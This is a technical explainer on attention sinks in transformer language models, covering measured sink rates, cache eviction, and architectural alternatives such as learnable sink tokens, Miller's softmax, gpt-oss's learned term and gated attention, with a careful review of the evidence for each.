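| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 39.2% | 27.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Limited attention scores | 46.4% | 33.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Limited attention scores | 54.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Normalized queries and keys | 54.8% | 40.8% |
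| Gemma 3 4B | Normalized queries and keys | 27.1% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Gated attention | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Gated attention | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Learned sink | 2.9% | 3.0% |

(The main text of *ValueDiff* gives 86% to 90% for the Llama models, which doesn't match its own table.)

*ValueDiff* groups the last seven models as "sink-suppressed", but the table supports this only for the last three. Qwen2.5 has none of the listed features, yet its rates are lower than those of Qwen3-4B, which normalizes its queries and keys. Something else must account for the difference between Qwen2.5 and Llama. Qwen2.5's sink rates also alternate between high and low from layer to layer.

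Local attention also makes the models harder to compare. In half of GPT-OSS-20B's layers, a token can attend only to the latest 128 tokens. In a text of 2,048 tokens, only the first 128 can attend to the first token, which limits the first token's average weight in those layers to about 6%. No head in those layers can pass the threshold, so the model's sink rate couldn't exceed 50% in this test. The measured 2.9% is far below that limit, so the windows explain only part of the low rate. Gemma 3 4B has windows of 1,024 tokens in some layers. To count as a sink, a head there would have to give the first token an average of about 60% of its attention wherever the window includes that token.

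A model with a sink rate near zero can still give its first token far more attention than an even split would. If attention were even, the average weight in the last column would be about 0.35%. The first token of Qwen3.5-4B receives almost ten times as much, although very few heads pass the threshold.

Models with sinks also differ in how their keys are arranged. *ValueDiff* measures the cosine of the angle between the first token's key and the average direction of the other keys, and treats a negative value as the mark of a sink. The cosine is −0.60 in Llama 3.1 8B but +0.18 in Qwen3-4B, even though more than half of Qwen3-4B's heads have a sink. A negative cosine is therefore not a reliable test for sinks in model families other than Llama.

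### Eviction and the sink rate

A model's sink rate is not enough to predict what happens when tokens leave the cache. Pythia has sinks, but in tests by Xiao and colleagues, window attention harmed Pythia-12B far less than Llama-2-7B.

Gu and colleagues trained small models with local attention and found that a sink formed at the first token of the text. Once that token was outside the attention window, the oldest token still in the window typically did not become a sink in its place. They observed the same in Mistral-7B. This supports the conjecture that evicting the first token would do little harm to models trained with local attention.

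*ValueDiff* argues that models with very low sink rates give less reason to protect the first tokens, as methods such as StreamingLLM do. Removing an average weight of 3.4% would increase the remaining weights only slightly, which also suggests this. But every eviction method in the study kept the first token, so the experiments don't show what happens without it.

A low sink rate gives no general protection against eviction. In one test, models worked on mathematics problems with a cache about a quarter as long as their average text. With only the first token and the most recent ones in the cache, Qwen3-4B kept 71.3% of its full-cache accuracy and GPT-OSS-20B kept 73.9%. Qwen3.5-4B kept 1.1% and Qwen3.5-9B kept 2.2%, although the scoring was stricter for these two. *ValueDiff* reports that the 4B model's output was no longer properly formatted. Since the first token was still in the cache,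 the loss of other tokens must have caused the collapse.

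## Models built with a place for surplus attention

StreamingLLM keeps the first tokens of a text because existing models already use them as sinks. Developers training a new model can give it another place to put surplus attention, so that no ordinary token has to serve as a sink. Xiao and colleagues tried two ways to do this in 2023, and companies have since released large models with related designs.

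### Three models of 160 million parameters

Xiao and colleagues trained three small models from scratch. One was an ordinary transformer. Another had an extra trainable token, the learnable sink token, at the start of every training text. The remaining model used a softmax that Evan Miller had proposed earlier that year, which adds 1 to the denominator:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / [1 + exp(sᵢ₁) + exp(sᵢ₂) + … + exp(sᵢᵢ)]

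With this formula, the weights no longer have to add up to one. If a head gives all three tokens of "The cat sat" a score of −10, the ordinary softmax gives each a weight of one third, but Miller's gives each less than 0.005%. A head can therefore contribute almost nothing by scoring every token low.

Since 1 is the exponential of 0, the formula is equivalent to an ordinary softmax with one extra token whose key and value are both zero. That imaginary token has a score of 0 for every query and adds nothing to the output, so Xiao and colleagues call this design "Zero Sink".

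They followed the Pythia-160M training recipe for 143,000 steps, changing only the batch size, then measured perplexity on the first PG19 book with a 1,024-token cache.

| Model | 0+1024 | 1+1023 | 2+1022 | 4+1020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| Miller's softmax | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| Learnable sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

In the rows for the ordinary model, the number before the plus sign counts the first tokens of the book. For the model with a sink token, it also counts that token, so 1+1023 means the sink token and no initial tokens from the book.

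For Miller's softmax, the paper's main text doesn't specify whether the count of initial tokens includes the imaginary zero token. If it does, the 0+1024 cache lacks the 1 in the denominator, and 1+1023 is Miller's formula with none of the book's initial tokens. If it doesn't, the 1 is always present, and the model's perplexity still rose to 29,214 when the start of the book left the cache.

The count probably includes the zero token. Xiao and colleagues write that Miller's softmax alleviates the problem to some extent but that the model still relies on "other initial tokens". They are unlikely to have written this if the model had done a thousand times worse than the ordinary one under window attention. If the count does include the zero token, losing the book's initial tokens raised the average loss by 0.10 with Miller's softmax and by 0.43 in the ordinary model.

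The learnable sink token worked better still. When the cache kept that token, also keeping the book's initial tokens made no difference. But evicting the sink token along with them raised the average loss by 4.23, about ten times the increase eviction caused in the ordinary model.

A dedicated sink concentrates the model's dependence in one token, but the model still needs that token. A second sink token doesn't serve as a backup, since the model trained with two needed both in the cache.

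The attention maps fit this. The model with a sink token attends to it strongly in all layers, including the bottom ones, where the ordinary model attends mostly to recent tokens. It also gives the other initial tokens less attention.

The extra token did not hurt ordinary performance. The loss curves were similar, and accuracy on the easier ARC questions was 45.6% with the token and 45.2% without it. Xiao and colleagues recommended training all future language models with a sink token, although at this scale pinning two ordinary tokens worked almost as well for streaming.

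### From a token to a constant

The sink token comes first in every text and can attend only to itself, so its hidden states never change. Once training is over, it amounts to a fixed key and a fixed value in every head. (With rotary embeddings, the key still rotates with the token's position.)

A designer can leave out the token and train these vectors directly. If k′ and v′ are a head's learned key and value, its output becomes

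oᵢ = [exp(sᵢ₁)v₁ + … + exp(sᵢᵢ)vᵢ + exp(bᵢ)v′] / [exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢᵢ) + exp(bᵢ)]

where bᵢ = qᵢ · k′ / √d. Researchers call k′ and v′ key and value biases. Setting both to zero gives Miller's softmax.

Sun, Chen and colleagues tried such biases in their work on massive activations, as did Gu and colleagues in their study of how sinks emerge. According to MIT HAN Lab, the results show that the biases can reduce massive activations and prevent a sink from forming in the text. The lab considers them essentially the same idea as the learnable sink token. One practical difference is that a program can mistakenly evict the sink token's keys and values from the cache, whereas the biases are part of the model's weights.

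OpenAI chose a simpler version for gpt-oss, the two open-weight models it released in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned bias in the softmax denominator of each attention head. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) gives the corresponding term, the exponential of a learned number. With z for that number, the attention weight is

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(z) + exp(sᵢ₁) + exp(sᵢ₂) + … + exp(sᵢᵢ)]

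Dividing the top and bottom by exp(z) turns this into Miller's formula with z subtracted from every score. Each head therefore learns how high a score must be to receive much attention.

This matters more in long texts. Suppose a head should give only 5% of its attention to the text as a whole. With Miller's formula, the exponentials of the scores must add up to 1/19. If all tokens have equal scores, each score must be about −9.9 in a 1,000-token text and about −14.5 in a 100,000-token text. The model has to produce such low scores through its queries and keys. With a learned z of 9.9, the scores in the 1,000-token text could be 0.

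| Design | Extra term in the denominator | Added to the head's output | Extra term varies with the query | Eviction can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable sink token | exp(qᵢ · k / √d) | The token's value | Yes | Yes |
| Key and value biases | exp(qᵢ · k′ / √d) | v′ | Yes | No |
| Miller's softmax | 1 | Nothing | No | No |
| gpt-oss | exp(z) | Nothing | No | No |

MIT HAN Lab sees this as a choice between flexibility and simplicity, because a sink token can match some queries better than others, while z is the same for every query. The share of attention that goes to exp(z) still varies, because when a query matches something in the text well, the other terms in the denominator grow and that share shrinks.

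### The learned term in gpt-oss

One learned number per head adds a negligible number of parameters to the gpt-oss models. Both models have 64 query heads per layer. The larger has 36 layers and 116.8 billion parameters, so it needs 2,304 of these numbers. The smaller has 24 layers and 20.9 billion parameters, so it needs 1,536.

OpenAI explains that the term lets a head "pay no attention to any tokens". MIT HAN Lab writes that the model card explicitly attributes the design to StreamingLLM, but the card only calls the term "similar to" both Miller's proposal and attention sinks, citing a source for each.

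(The terminology has become confusing as a result. *Affine-Scaled Attention* uses "attention sink" for the learned term in the denominator, which isn't a token at all.)

OpenAI's description of the architecture doesn't compare gpt-oss with a model that lacks the term, so it is hard to judge how much the term contributes. *Affine-Scaled Attention* mentions reports that it makes training more stable. MIT HAN Lab speculates that it also helped OpenAI store the models at about four bits per parameter, because models with sinks tend to have extreme activations, which are hard to store at low precision. The connection is indirect, because OpenAI compressed the feed-forward weights, while the extreme values occur in the hidden states.

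Half of gpt-oss's layers have a 128-token window, so in longer texts the first token falls out of their reach. The model was trained under this condition, which is fairly direct evidence that it can do without its first token in those layers. The learned term may not be the reason, since small windows alone prevented sinks in the models of Gu and colleagues. The windowed layers provide no evidence about how eviction would affect the other layers, which can attend to the whole text, up to 131,072 tokens.

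### Gated attention

A gate leaves the softmax alone and scales down what comes out of it. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared about 30 variants of this idea. The best one multiplies each head's output by a gate computed from the current token:

o′ᵢ = gᵢ ⊙ oᵢ, with gᵢ = σ(xᵢW)

Here xᵢ is the token's normalized hidden state, W is a learned matrix and ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The sigmoid function σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) keeps each gate value between 0 and 1. When the gate is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing, whatever its attention weights are. The weights still add up to one, but the head no longer has to attend to a token with a tiny value vector to keep its output small.

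In their main experiments, Qiu and colleagues used mixture-of-experts models trained on 400 billion tokens. The models have 15 billion parameters, of which 2.54 billion are active for each token. The activation column in the table shows the largest hidden-state value in each layer, averaged over the layers.

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to the first token | Mean largest activation | Perplexity |
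|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Separate for every coordinate of every head | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One number per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| Applied to the values before attention | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Learned, but the same for every token | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

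In the model without a gate, one layer gave the first token 83% of its attention, compared with 4% in the same layer of the model with the best gate.

The last row gives the best evidence about the cause. Its gate has the same position and inputs as the best gate but can't close, and the sink stays almost as strong as without a gate. Sharing one gate among all heads or using a gate that can't respond to the current token also leaves much of the sink in place. These results fit the no-op account, in which each head needs its own way to switch off for particular tokens.

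Moving the gate to the values reduced the largest activations by 88%, but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention, so the sink can persist even when massive activations shrink. Qiu and colleagues describe this as no reduction in attention to the first token, although their figures show a drop of about a third.

They also describe their best models as free of attention sinks, which slightly overstates the result. The first token still gets 4.8% of the attention, more than 20 times the average of about 0.2% that an even split would give it in a text of 4,096 tokens, the length they trained on.

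Gating also improved perplexity, but removing the sink can't be the whole reason, because the gate that never closes achieved nearly half of the improvement with the sink intact. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to non-linearity. Without a gate, a head applies one learned matrix to produce the values and then another to write its output to the residual stream. Together, the two are equivalent to a single, more limited matrix. The gate adds a non-linear step between them, which lets the head compute more.

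Extra parameters don't explain the improvement either. A gate with one number per head adds 1.6 million parameters and lowers perplexity to 5.792, while four additional experts add 400 million and lower it only to 5.964. Gating adds less than 2% to the running time.

Gating also made training more stable. In one comparison, a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters failed to train at a high learning rate, while the gated version trained normally. Qiu and colleagues suggest that smaller activations cause fewer rounding errors in the 16-bit arithmetic used for training.

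### Long texts with and without a gate

To test how models handle long texts, Qiu and colleagues took models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and continued training them on texts of 32,000 tokens. They then extended the models' context to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, a method that changes the rotation speeds of rotary embeddings so that a model can handle greater distances between tokens. The table gives the models' scores on RULER.

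| Model | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate, before YaRN | 88.89 | 85.88 | 83.15 | 79.50 | – | – |
| Gate, before YaRN | 90.56 | 87.11 | 84.61 | 79.77 | – | – |
| No gate, after YaRN | 82.90 | 71.52 | 61.23 | 37.94 | 37.51 | 31.65 |
| Gate, after YaRN | 88.13 | 80.01 | 76.74 | 72.88 | 66.60 | 58.82 |

Before the extension, the gate made little difference, and the two models performed almost equally at 32,000 tokens. The sink evidently interfered little with retrieval at lengths used in training.

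After the extension, the gated model scored far higher than the model without a gate, partly because the latter had become worse at lengths it could already handle. At 32,000 tokens, YaRN lowered the score of the model without a gate by more than 41 points and that of the gated model by about 7. The gated model's advantage at 128,000 tokens may therefore have less to do with memory than with how well each model performs after its position encoding changes.

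Qiu and colleagues hypothesize that a sink depends on a particular match between queries and the first token's key, which YaRN disturbs, while a gate doesn't depend on positions. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation. All these runs kept the whole text in the cache, so they don't show whether a gated model still works after its first tokens leave the cache.

### A test on models of one million parameters

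In September 2026, a much smaller experiment failed to reproduce the effect of gating on the sink. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) trained models of about one million parameters on a laptop processor. The models had to find a pair of symbols planted in a 96-token sequence and predict the next token throughout. They trained each design three times, from different random starting points, or seeds.

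| Model | Attention to the first token | Standard deviation across seeds | Mean largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 31.6% | 19.8 points | 74.9 |
| With a gate | 26.1% | 17.5 points | 36.2 |

The gate halved the largest activations, but attention to the first token was only 5.5 percentage points lower with it. That share ranged from 8.9% to 45.5% across the three ordinary models, so a difference this small could easily be chance. With that much variation, it would take about 90 runs of each design for a true difference of 5.5 points to reach twice its standard error.

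Rizwan and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive and give a good reason not to count it against gating. Their gates had an average value of 0.686, whereas the best gates of Qiu and colleagues averaged 0.116. The small models had not learned to close their gates, so the gates could do little to remove the sink. These models had trained for 1,500 steps on about 2.3 million tokens, less than a hundred-thousandth of the 400 billion tokens in the original experiment. Sun, Canziani and colleagues did find that gates largely removed the sinks in models with 7 billion parameters.

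The effect of the training loss was clearer. When the loss counted only the answer at the end of each sequence, attention to the first token fell from 31.6% to 4.9%, with all three runs between 4.6% and 5.1%. A head that has to produce useful output at only one position has little surplus attention.

Rizwan and colleagues conclude from this that the objective produces the sink, "not the architecture". Their control kept the architecture the same, so it supports only the claim about the objective. Gu and colleagues kept the objective and replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, and the sink nearly disappeared. A sink seems to require both a softmax and many positions at which the head has little to add.

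The models also barely learned the task. They found the right symbol about 30% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing at random among the candidates in the sequence. A test this small can show that an untrained gate does not remove a sink, but not what a trained gate does in a model thousands of times larger.

### Released models with a gate or a learned term

At least two families of open-weight models besides gpt-oss have adopted one of these designs. *ValueDiff* lists Alibaba's Qwen3.5 as using gated attention, and Rizwan and colleagues describe gates in Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of one million tokens.

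| Model | Outlet for surplus attention | Other layers |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | Learned term in every head's softmax | Half of the layers have a 128-token window |
| Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B | Gate on the output of full attention | Most layers use linear attention |
| Kimi K3 | Gate on the output of full attention | 69 of 93 layers use linear attention |

Linear attention layers replace the growing cache with a fixed-size state, much as Mamba does. They keep no separate key and value for each token, so the first token can't be evicted from them. In Kimi K3, tokens can be evicted only from the 24 layers that don't use linear attention.

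The mixture of layer types also makes it harder to attribute a low sink rate to the gate. The 1.5% sink rate that *ValueDiff* measured in Qwen3.5-4B covers only the model's eight full-attention layers. Those layers differ from Llama's both in having a gate and in working alongside many layers of another kind.

Rizwan and colleagues have published a plan to measure Kimi K3's sink at seven lengths, from 4,000 tokens to one million. They will count the sink as removed if the first token receives less than 5% of the attention at every length, and as still present if it receives more than 20% at any length. They had not run the test when they published the plan, which doesn't include evicting the first tokens.

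### Evicting the first tokens

In principle, a gate should make eviction much less harmful. The model computes the gate from the current token's hidden state, so deleting cache entries doesn't change the gate in that layer. In the earlier example of ten dormant heads, eviction raised their combined output from 0.16 to 3.2. With gates of 0.02, the output after eviction would be about 0.06, well below the active head's output of 1.

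A learned term in the denominator should help because it stays in the softmax when tokens leave the cache, so a head that relies on it keeps a near-zero output. The benefit depends on the model using the term instead of the first token. In GPT-OSS-20B, which has a sink rate of 2.9%, about 45 of the 1,536 heads still give the first token more than 30% of their attention. In Qwen3.5-4B, only about two of the 128 full-attention heads do. Losing the first token would disturb those heads most, and the effect on the model could be out of proportion to their number if some of them are important.

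The most direct test of these designs is still the one that used models with 160 million parameters. The model with Miller's softmax performed only slightly worse after the book's initial tokens left the cache, on the likelier reading of its row in the results. The model with a learnable sink token performed no worse, as long as the sink token itself stayed in the cache.

*ValueDiff* evaluates larger models but keeps the first token in every run, so it doesn't test what happens when that token is removed. With a quarter of an 8,192-token text in the cache, StreamingLLM retained 40.1% of the full-cache score on RULER in Llama 3.1 8B, 42.0% in Qwen3.5-4B and 39.3% in GPT-OSS-20B. These figures don't show the additional loss that *ValueDiff* suggests StreamingLLM should suffer in models with weak sinks. Most of the loss probably comes from the missing text. Isolating the sink's effect would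 require running the same model twice, once with the 2,048 most recent tokens in the cache and once with the first token and the 2,047 most recent.

Initial tokens can also matter for their content. In the mathematics test where Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy collapsed, about a quarter of its failures were replies that the message contained no problem, because the program had evicted the question from the cache.
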